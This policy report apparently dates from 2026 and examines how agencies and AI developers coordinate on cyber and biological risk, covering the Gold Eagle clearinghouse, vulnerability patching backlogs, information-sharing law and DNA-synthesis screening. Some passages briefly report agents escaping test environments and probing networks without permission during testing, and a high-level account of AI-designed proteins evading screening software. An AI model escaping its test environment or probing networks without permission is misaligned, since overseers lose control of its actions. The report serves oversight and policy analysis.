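All the pollution studies rely on factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that closer monitoring could make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. A fall in reported pollution might therefore partly reflect changes in reporting. Bennear checked for one such change by testing whether planning laws affected how many chemicals a factory listed.

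### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Chemical companies could break their promises under Responsible Care with little risk, while INPO's members had to worry about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested more directly whether such pressure matters. It examined which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 improved their compliance. Some of these facilities had formally committed to finding and correcting their own violations.

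Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Unfortunately, facilities with poor records are the ones a regulator would most like to reform. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

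The findings about threats and surveillance could both hold if companies that commit freely already want to improve and regular inspections keep them from neglecting their commitments, while companies that sign to escape a penalty lose interest once the threat has passed. In that case, part of the difference lies in which companies volunteer, and a government couldn't get the same results just by making fewer threats. The facilities Short and Toffel studied were also subject to the Clean Air Act throughout, so none of them was choosing between a voluntary commitment and a law.

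The Joint Commitment of September 2026 doesn't fit these conditions very well. Companies signed it about three months after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so they had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Their own directors and auditors they hire will monitor whether they keep it.

### What carries over to AI

Having so few frontier developers makes cooperation easier to organise but much harder to evaluate. King and Lenox left accidents out of their study because they are too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. The chemical plants in the later study had about 1.3 serious accidents per 100 plants a year. If six AI developers each had disasters at that rate, there would be about a 68% chance of no disasters in five years. A policy that halved the danger would raise this to about 82%. Five years without a disaster would therefore be very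 weak evidence that the policy had worked, and we might not want to wait for disasters to provide stronger evidence.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so officials could learn from them sooner. OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is already enough to look for patterns. But people would have to agree on what to count. Near Reagan airport, the number of close encounters ranged from 5.6 to 390 a month depending on the definition, even though radar can measure aircraft positions. Two developers could easily disagree about whether an agent that probed a network without permission had escaped, misbehaved or done what the test prompted it to do.

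An industry also needs a measure that companies can't improve by writing better documents. Airlines count deaths, factories count injuries, and chemical plants estimate the pounds of each poison they release. AI developers can measure how long a safeguard holds up against skilled attackers, or how often agents break out of test environments, but the results depend on who attacks and how hard they try. Until there is an agreed measure, a regulator may grade companies on their frameworks and promises, and Responsible Care's members would have scored well on those.

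AI also changes faster than any of these industries. *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 review by Congress's auditors, noted that the joint programme had concentrated on the causes of past accidents. This was sensible for airliners, which fly for decades and keep failing in similar ways. A flaw in one AI model may disappear in the next, which will have new abilities that nobody has tested. But poor isolation of test environments or weak monitoring could cause trouble with any model, so shared incident data would probably stay useful longest on these subjects.

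The comparison between accidents and pollution may be the most helpful for deciding where to rely on dialogue. A developer loses heavily if a thief steals its model weights, much as a chemical company does if its plant explodes, so it has good reason to accept the government's advice on security even without a law. If a customer uses the model to carry out an attack, the harm falls mostly on other people, as it does with pollution, and the remedy may be an expensive delay. Experience with Responsible Care suggests that companies will do less about that kind of danger unless somebody checks on them.

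## How would agencies and developers coordinate on cyber risk?

In other industries, voluntary programmes worked best when companies were protecting themselves as well as the public, as is often the case in cyber defence. A developer whose model finds a flaw in somebody else's software has little to lose by reporting it, and the developer's own customers are safer once the software's maker repairs it. In the summer of 2026 the American government set up a national clearinghouse that relies on this shared interest. So far, the shortage of people to repair flaws looks like a bigger problem than any reluctance to report them.

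### Who does what

Six American bodies share most of the work.

| Body | Main job | Can it make a company fix a flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers intelligence on foreign hackers and runs the classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability | No |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian federal networks and coordinates the disclosure of software flaws | No, but it can order civilian federal agencies to fix their own systems |
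| Treasury | Leads the new clearinghouse | Not through the clearinghouse |
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | No |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | No |
| FBI | Investigates computer crime | No, but it can pursue people who exploit the flaw |

In the June 2026 executive order that set up the clearinghouse and the benchmarks, the White House also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

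Treasury is an odd choice to lead the clearinghouse. One reason for choosing it is that large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has worked on flaw disclosure for decades, objected that researchers and software makers trust CISA and its partners but have no such relationship with Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had already given the job to CISA. He would restore that agency's staff instead of building something new.

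### The clearinghouse

The order gave Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It was already receiving reports when it was announced.

Gold Eagle is mainly meant to keep participants from duplicating each other's software scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, and get the most dangerous ones repaired first. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said that engineers from government and industry would work on the repairs together and use Mythos, among other models, to look for flaws. A month earlier, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline.

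Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the initiative coordinates repairs but does not order them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Officials also did not name the participating companies, though Anthropic had said it would join. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that persuading companies to contribute could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges.

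Official descriptions of Gold Eagle soon became more modest. At the launch, the White House (2026) presented it as "a new operational model for cyber defense". A month later, CISA described it in a fact sheet as "a software capability" for collecting and checking reports of flaws found by AI, and for removing duplicates. Each report that passes opens a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an older platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs with the government. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA intends Gold Eagle to supplement companies' own work on flaws.

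A good sorting system would still be useful. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that other products depend on, and AI-generated bug reports have overwhelmed many of these volunteers. But the launch statement gave no figures for flaws received or repaired, and Moussouris warned that without a baseline, nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped.

### One flaw, from discovery to publication

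Suppose the invented developer whose model found an unknown flaw in software that controls water pumps reports the flaw to Gold Eagle.

| Step | What happens | Harm from delay | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The model finds the flaw and writes a working attack | Somebody else's model may find it too | A thief gets the attack along with the flaw |
| Validation | Engineers reproduce the attack on a copy of the software | The report waits in a queue while utilities stay exposed | Attackers learn of a flaw the maker hasn't heard about |
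| Removal of duplicates | Analysts check public records and old cases, then open a new one | Two teams work on one flaw and neglect another | Old cases may expose other unrepaired flaws |
| Private notice | An analyst puts the developer in touch with the software's maker | The maker cannot start work | Attackers can strike before a patch exists |
| Patch | The maker writes and tests a repair | Utilities have only stopgap defences | A draft shows attackers where to look |
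| Distribution | Utilities install the patch or block the attack another way | Attackers study the patch and hit those without it | The patch itself now gives the flaw away |
| Publication | The maker and CISA issue warnings, and a public database lists the flaw | Makers of similar products don't know to check their own | There is little left to leak |

The middle steps follow established practice. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory handles flaws for CISA. Its analysts check whether a flaw is already in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list that gives each known flaw a number. If it isn't, they open a case and help the finder and the product's maker communicate, preferably through VINCE.

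Validation could be the first source of delay. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that handles VINCE reports, could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought that concerns about validation were "probably a bit outdated", because companies using Mythos and similar models had become better at separating real flaws from false ones. He may be right about the most skilled users, but a clearinghouse open to everyone will also receive reports from people with worse models and less patience.

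Patching is a harder problem, partly because attackers can now use AI to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security firm Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers exploited the flaws. A water utility may also be unable to install a patch quickly, or at all, if its control system is old or custom-built. CISA's diagram of the process therefore includes other defences, such as signatures that let a network's monitoring system recognise an attempted attack.

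Such defences would help most if utilities had them before the flaw became public, but each early warning adds to the risk of a leak. If the analysts told 10 utilities, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. With 50 utilities it would be about 40%. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, whether or not a patch exists, which at least prevents a slow company from keeping the flaw from its customers indefinitely.

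The database is another danger, because a thief could take hundreds of unrepaired flaws at once, along with evidence of which ones matter most. Recent security failures in government make such a theft plausible. Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that keys to CISA's cloud computing accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that somebody broke into systems at Treasury's financial crimes unit in late November, and that the CIA and FBI had also suffered breaches. There is no sign that the Treasury intruder reached Gold Eagle, and Carnegie Mellon, not Treasury, runs VINCE. Still, a developer might reasonably question whether whoever held its worst findings could keep them secure.

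Even the publication of a flaw can be delayed. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI tools are flooding the CVE catalogue with newly found flaws and making its data much less reliable. Many organisations use the catalogue to decide what to repair, so a late or inaccurate entry could leave a utility exposed after the patch is ready.

### What happened with Mythos

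Anthropic faced this problem on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back from the public in April 2026. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

This arrangement can shorten the process considerably. If a browser company uses Mythos to search its own code, it finds the flaw itself, so nobody has to notify it privately and fewer people know about the flaw. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) presents Glasswing as proof that disclosure works better when industry leads it. It warns that a state-run clearinghouse could encourage groupthink and regulatory capture, and could let officials see developers' algorithms and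 model weights on the pretext of coordinating scans.

The results are less encouraging at the patching stage. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws it has reported to software makers. In July, Moussouris counted nearly 1,600 valid flaws, of which makers had patched only 97, or about 6%. She also wrote that the dashboard's count of patches had stayed at 27 since 22 May, and did not explain why the two figures differ. If 97 is right and those patches took about three months, patching the rest at the same pace would take almost four years.

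That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Makers may fix the worst flaws first and get faster with practice, and the dashboard may leave out flaws that Glasswing members found and quietly fixed in their own products. But it's hard to find an estimate in which repairs keep up with discoveries. Moussouris concludes that finding bugs "was never the bottleneck". Early access gives defenders a head start, but they lose much of it if they can't fix what they find before other developers' models catch up.

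More clearinghouses won't necessarily help. By the time Gold Eagle opened, the Linux Foundation had started Akrites to coordinate disclosure, Chainguard had started Athena, and IBM and Red Hat were selling fixes through Lightwell. Anthropic and Microsoft support Akrites, and Cybersecurity Dive lists Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase among Athena's partners. Lorenc expects the organisers to agree on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Stamos thinks the private sector is doing well enough without the government.

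Unlike these schemes, the government has intelligence about what foreign states and criminal gangs are trying to attack. The NSA might know that hackers are interested in a particular pump controller, and that could move an obscure flaw to the top of the repair list. But officials could not set one order of repairs for everybody. Moussouris points out that a hospital and a bank face different risks from the same flaw, so each has to make the final choice itself. She would rather governments pay open-source maintainers and consider making commercial software companies liable for flaws.

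### Eleven years of protected sharing

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove legal reasons for companies to stay silent about cyber threats. The act protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of an attack or ways to stop one. It also exempts the information from public-records requests and gives companies some protection from antitrust law and regulators. Gold Eagle relies on these protections.

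The act's protections fit some AI findings better than others. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so it should cover the pump flaw. A developer's discovery that its new model is unusually good at finding such flaws seems less likely to qualify, because it is a fact about the model. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies unsure of their protection to ask their lawyers whether a contract could fill the gap.

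The law has also become unreliable. It first expired on 30 September 2025 and stayed lapsed for six weeks until Congress revived it in a bill to reopen the government, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It expired again on 30 January 2026, and Congress restored it four days later. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes that renewal as retroactive, which helps companies that kept sharing during the gap, though they couldn't have counted on it at the time. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a further stopgap moved the next expiry from the end of September to 11 December.

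Few people seem to want the law to expire. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The administration also wants a ten-year extension, and one of its officials said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

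The extent of the damage from a long lapse is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that the government could again be unaware of current threats, and that information sharing between companies might collapse. It adds that the government's automated system might survive, because officials had begun building it under other laws. After the first lapse, Cybersecurity Dive suggested that companies that had stopped sharing might not bother to resume for a two-month extension.

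Legal protection didn't guarantee much sharing even when the law was secure. Automated Indicator Sharing lets agencies and companies exchange technical indicators of cyber threats, such as the internet addresses that hackers use. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One important cause was that a federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general also criticised CISA's efforts to recruit participants. The act protected companies throughout those two years, so fear of lawsuits can't explain the fall. Volume is a crude measure, since one good warning can be worth more than many outdated ones, but the system is fragile if it can lose so much of its volume when one contributor leaves.

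CISA tried something closer to dialogue in August 2021, when it set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative so that its staff and companies could plan for attacks together as well as exchange data. The collaborative ran two exercises on AI incidents in 2024. In January 2025 it published a playbook explaining how AI companies, including frontier developers, could voluntarily report attacks and flaws. CISA then lost about a third of its staff during 2025. The administration also ended one of the main arrangements for working with infrastructure companies and froze many partnerships, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

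### When Congress stopped relying on volunteers

A company may earn some credit for reporting a flaw in another company's product, but it risks embarrassment and lawsuits when it reports a break-in to its own systems. Congress eventually treated reports of break-ins differently.

In December 2020 the security firm FireEye announced that hackers had broken into its network. Its investigation uncovered a Russian spying campaign that had entered federal agencies unnoticed through SolarWinds software. Senators worried that no law had required FireEye to tell the government. The following May, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major fuel pipeline after criminals attacked the company with ransomware. Colonial told the FBI but did not contact CISA directly.

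In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Organisations that run important services will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The act keeps some of the advantages of dialogue by exempting reports from public-records requests and barring regulators from punishing a company solely on the basis of what it reported. But if a company fails to report, CISA can demand the information and issue a subpoena.

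Officials usually cannot count the incidents that nobody reports, but the FBI later obtained good evidence of how much voluntary reporting misses. For about seven months it had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom the gang had attacked. The bureau's director said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. One gang's victims may not be typical of ransomware victims in general.

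The new duty has been slow to take effect because it needs a detailed rule from CISA. The agency proposed one in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 316,000 organisations, which many companies called far too broad. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for a final version and moved its target to May 2026. Even then, more than four years would have passed between the law and the rule, whereas the administration took six weeks to launch Gold Eagle. The difference in speed is a fair point in favour of voluntary arrangements, although launching a clearinghouse is much easier than deciding what 316,000 organisations must report.

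The reporting law would not replace Gold Eagle, because a utility would have nothing to report until someone exploited the pump flaw. Wiley Rein tells companies to keep reporting active attacks through existing channels rather than the clearinghouse.

### Too many coordinators

Neither arrangement gives AI developers a permanent place to share information about attacks on their models with one another and with the industries that use those models. Other industries have information sharing and analysis centres for this, usually run by their members. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. It would send warnings about AI security to all critical infrastructure sectors.

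Trout and colleagues were still recommending such a centre in 2026, and thought it needed long-term authorisation from Congress. Their report on insuring AI systems also proposes an anonymous reporting database at NIST, like the one NASA runs for pilots. But they would make disclosure of severe incidents compulsory, which suggests that even people who want more voluntary sharing don't expect developers to report the worst incidents voluntarily.

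A new centre would be one of many bodies working on cyber risk. In October, President Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure, which overlaps with the work of both CISA and the National Cyber Director. CISA had no visible part in the task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The developer with the pump flaw could now plausibly call Gold Eagle, CISA, CAISI, the NSA or the task force. Even if all five received the warning, it might not reach any water company if each assumed that another was telling the utilities.

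The unpublished criteria for trusted partners make this worse for small organisations. One hope behind the June order is that local utilities will get advanced defensive tools, but a utility can't find out how to qualify for early access to a model, and a rural water company may not even know that partners are being selected. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns developers that they could lose government contracts or their own chance of becoming a trusted partner if they stay out of the voluntary framework.

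The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and that federally funded research centres independently assess the standards behind the NSA's benchmarks. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, and many already have secure buildings and suitable staff. One suggested candidate is the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, which may not have enough analysts for its current work.

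## How would agencies and developers coordinate on biological risk?

Utilities can install a patch for faulty pump software, however slowly, but a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can add safeguards or postpone the release, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Officials and developers therefore have to concentrate on keeping dangerous help, and the materials needed to act on it, away from the few people who would misuse them.

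Testing for biological risk is also slower than testing for hacking. A hacking test ends when the model gets into the simulated network, which took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours. Nobody can responsibly run the biological equivalent, so testers rely on exam questions, harmless laboratory tasks and expert judgement. Suppose 20 beginners attempt a harmless task with a model's help and 20 without it, and six of the first group succeed but only two of the second. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would be very unlikely to produce such a gap. But supervising 200 beginners in a laboratory could take months, and by then the developer may have a newer model.

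Testing AI models for biological risk can itself be dangerous. A good test question identifies something a weapon-maker would need to know, and a correct answer supplies it. Even a score could help a weapon-maker if it revealed which model was best at a particular task. A biological finding may also have to stay secret indefinitely, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has installed the patch.

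### Many experts and no clear lead

No single American agency has all the knowledge that such tests require.

| Body | What it can contribute | Its role in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), including the National Institutes of Health | Expertise in infectious disease, medicine and public health | Will keep a list of approved DNA suppliers; the institutes belong to the TRAINS Taskforce |
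| Department of Energy's national laboratories | Scientists who can work with classified data | Take part in model testing through TRAINS |
| Department of Homeland Security | Knowledge of threats inside the country | Belongs to TRAINS |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Coordination of science policy | Had the job of replacing the government's DNA-screening rules |
| NIST, including CAISI | Measurement, and testing agreements with developers | Tests AI models and will check DNA-screening software |
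| FBI | Criminal investigation | Will receive reports of suspicious DNA orders |

CAISI comes closest to being the lead agency on AI models. According to NIST, the commerce secretary has made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. But CAISI has no authority over the health department or the laboratories, so it has to ask for their experts.

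Executive Order 14409 doesn't fill the gap, because its threshold depends on cyber capability alone. A model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore never qualify for the order's 30-day review. Nobody has been given a role for biology equivalent to the NSA director's. The order doesn't name the health or energy departments, although it allows for coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate".

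Biological testing depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements, the TRAINS Taskforce and each developer's own safety framework. The August framework might also cover it, since that framework reportedly applies to models that pose a national security risk, but outsiders can't check because it is unpublished.

Even a developer willing to share information could find too few people at the agencies able to assess it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that staff and budget cuts have stalled important biosecurity work at HHS. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

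### What could happen to a worrying test result

Suppose the hypothetical developer's next model gives the company's biologists unusually useful answers about a dangerous virus. The company first has to stop those answers from spreading internally. It could move the transcripts to a restricted system, record which version of the model produced them, and list everyone who has read them. In its first call to CAISI, the company only needs to give the general subject, the type of test and how worried it is, without any biological detail.

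CAISI could then assemble experts with the right clearances and specialities through TRAINS. Working in a classified setting, they would repeat the test on a version of the model without safeguards. They would have to judge whether the answers were correct and how much they added to what somebody could learn from a textbook, a search engine or an older model. A fluent summary of published research might alarm a computer scientist but not a virologist, who might also notice a short practical remark that everyone else had missed.

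If the experts confirmed the danger, they could write a list of warning signs that the developer could legally hold, as government specialists did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The developer would use the list to build or improve a filter, and the testers would try to get past it. They would also need to try many harmless questions, because vaccine researchers ask about dangerous viruses every day and a filter that blocked all their questions would do some harm to medicine. One remedy is to give verified scientists more access than anonymous users. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) note in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that others have proposed this for the most capable biological AI tools.

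Other developers' models may have the same ability, so they need a warning too. They don't need the transcripts.

| Recipient | What they would receive | What they could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared experts | The model without safeguards, the questions and the full answers | The developer's users' conversations |
| The developer's safeguards team | Warning signs and the results of attacks on its filter | The classified reasons for each sign |
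| Other developers | The general subject, the warning signs and an offer of the same test | The questions, the answers and the first developer's name |
| Makers of DNA-screening software | An update or a restricted test set, if the finding concerns DNA | The rest of the model's answers |
| The public | The fact that testers found a weakness, when the developer fixed it and who confirmed the repair | Any detail that would help someone repeat it |

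The safest way to warn another developer is probably for government experts to test its model without sharing the test. They could ask each company's model the same secret questions and return a score with some advice. The questions would stay in one place, and no company could train its model on them.

Coordination would work only for companies that agreed to take part. CAISI gives each developer its results in confidence, so if it found a danger in one company's model, it would presumably need that company's permission to warn the others, unless it could describe the danger without revealing its source. The company could also warn others through the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. But xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not a Forum member in May 2026, so a warning sent only through the Forum might not reach it. Neither route would be likely to reach a foreign company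 that publishes its model for anyone to download.

### How Microsoft handled a gap in DNA screening

A good example already exists among companies that make DNA to order, where people found a biosecurity weakness, fixed it in confidence and published the result without revealing the dangerous details. A researcher sends a supplier a genetic sequence, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it back. Many suppliers use software to compare orders with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check the customer's identity when an order looks suspicious. Ordering DNA is one of the few steps where someone else has to handle a dangerous digital design before it becomes a physical object.

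In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They wanted to know whether AI protein design tools could alter a toxic protein enough to get past screening software while preserving its structure and perhaps its effect. Horvitz says in Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* that they could. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which the team later published in *Science*, reports that the tools were open-source. Keeping quiet about the problem would therefore not have stopped somebody else from finding it.

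The researchers handled the gap much as they would a newly found software flaw. They told a small group at the workshop, then spent 10 months working in confidence with screening companies, DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and from Aclid, a screening company, so some of the people who knew about the gap were able to close it.

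The team sent its computer-generated sequences to four developers of screening software. Before the repairs, the software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Particle News' *Microsoft-led study exposes AI biosecurity gap* reports that after the repairs, it caught about 97% of the variants that the researchers considered most likely to work. The improvement was clearly large, though we can't calculate its exact size because the first figure is a count and the second is a rate.

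Three of the four software developers deployed an update. The fourth may have had a good reason not to, since a more sensitive filter also delays more harmless orders, but nobody in the project could require it to. The team worked only on computers and never made the proteins, so it doesn't know how many would have been harmful. Not making them was the responsible choice, and the same caution is why biological tests so often end in an estimate.

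The importance of a 3% miss rate depends on what happens after the other 97% are caught. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, someone who kept submitting variants would set off about 32 alarms for every order that got through. Those alarms would be very useful to an investigator who saw them all, but if they went to separate companies that each refused an order without telling anyone, the pattern might go unnoticed.

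Publication caused the most disagreement. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could check and extend the work, while others wanted to withhold more of it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, which was to publish the main findings in October 2025 and sort the data and software into tiers by how dangerous they were. Scientists who want the restricted material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and state their identity, employer and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes secrecy terms.

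Under Microsoft's arrangement, IBBIS can release material if the danger passes, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment from Microsoft pays for this. Frontier developers could use a similar arrangement for biological test results, which otherwise tend to be either public or visible only to the company and its testers. The committee would have considerable power over who could check a developer's claims, so its members should not all come from the industry.

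This is strong evidence that confidential cooperation can repair a biological safeguard without a law, but weaker evidence of what a developer would do after finding a serious danger in its own product. Microsoft used tools that anyone could download to find a flaw in other companies' screening software. Fixing it improved those companies' products and did not delay a Microsoft release. Our hypothetical developer might have to postpone its best model, which would give it much more to lose by being equally candid.

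### Suppliers that don't volunteer

Better screening tools only help at suppliers that use them. Zakaria and colleagues cite IBBIS data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the largest suppliers commonly screen, so the share of orders screened is probably much higher than 10%, but someone trying to avoid screening needs to find only one supplier that doesn't do it.

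DNA synthesis companies began screening orders before governments asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Leading suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check both orders and customers. The US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance in 2010. Although China has no national screening policy, major Chinese suppliers such as BGI have also joined the consortium, which is an achievement for a voluntary body.

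Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which consortium members did little better than other suppliers. A fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 members (92%) and 24 of the 25 non-members (96%). This was one test, and the orders were for fragments, which are harder to recognise than a complete gene. Some members may have followed their own rules correctly, in which case the rules were too weak and recruiting more members would not have helped much.

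Zakaria and colleagues attribute the low uptake partly to a free-rider problem. A supplier that screens pays for staff and software and sometimes delays an order, while a rival that doesn't can sell faster and more cheaply. They also stress that many suppliers in poorer countries have never received a clear request to screen, so they haven't necessarily refused. Two of the paper's four authors work for organisations that provide screening tools, which gives them an interest in wider screening. However, major American suppliers have also endorsed legislation that would apply to the whole market.

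The American government tried using its research money as leverage, but a funding condition set by one administration proved almost as easy to unsettle as a voluntary agreement. In 2024, the Biden administration published a framework that would require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screened their orders. President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, and that May he told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked in a letter whether a replacement existed. The White House issued one on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

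The new policy is considerably stricter. Approved suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which could allow one investigator to see those from many companies. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

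CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) describes a policy under which NIST will set standards and check screening software against them. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of approved suppliers. Suppliers' own assurances will no longer be enough. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Britain and the European Union have taken different routes.

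| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest position | Policy issued in November 2026, with duties phased in until October 2027 | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; ministers were considering a law in August 2026 | Proposed regulation, at first reading in the European Parliament in June 2026 |
| Who would have to act | Federally funded researchers and the suppliers that sell to them | Nobody, under the guidance | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
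| Penalty | Loss of federal funding | None, under the guidance | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
| Who could stay outside | Private buyers, and suppliers that serve only them | Any supplier | Suppliers that don't sell in the EU |

The British plans are the least settled. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that one option is to amend existing law to make DNA suppliers verify that their customers are legitimate. In October the government also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says is backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. This money supports cooperation but does not require DNA suppliers to check orders.

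EU health ministers held their first debate on the proposed regulation on 16 June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. None of the three yet has a rule in force that makes every supplier screen, so nobody can compare the results of a full legal duty with those of voluntary screening. Decades of voluntary effort persuaded most of the big suppliers to screen, but many others did not join. The American funding condition will also leave a gap, because an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

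A national law could also affect suppliers in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and that a rule for anyone selling to them could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would want to keep their American customers. They also warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might shape the rules in their favor. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, have bipartisan support. NTI wants legislators to merge them into a law that covers all suppliers and has NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

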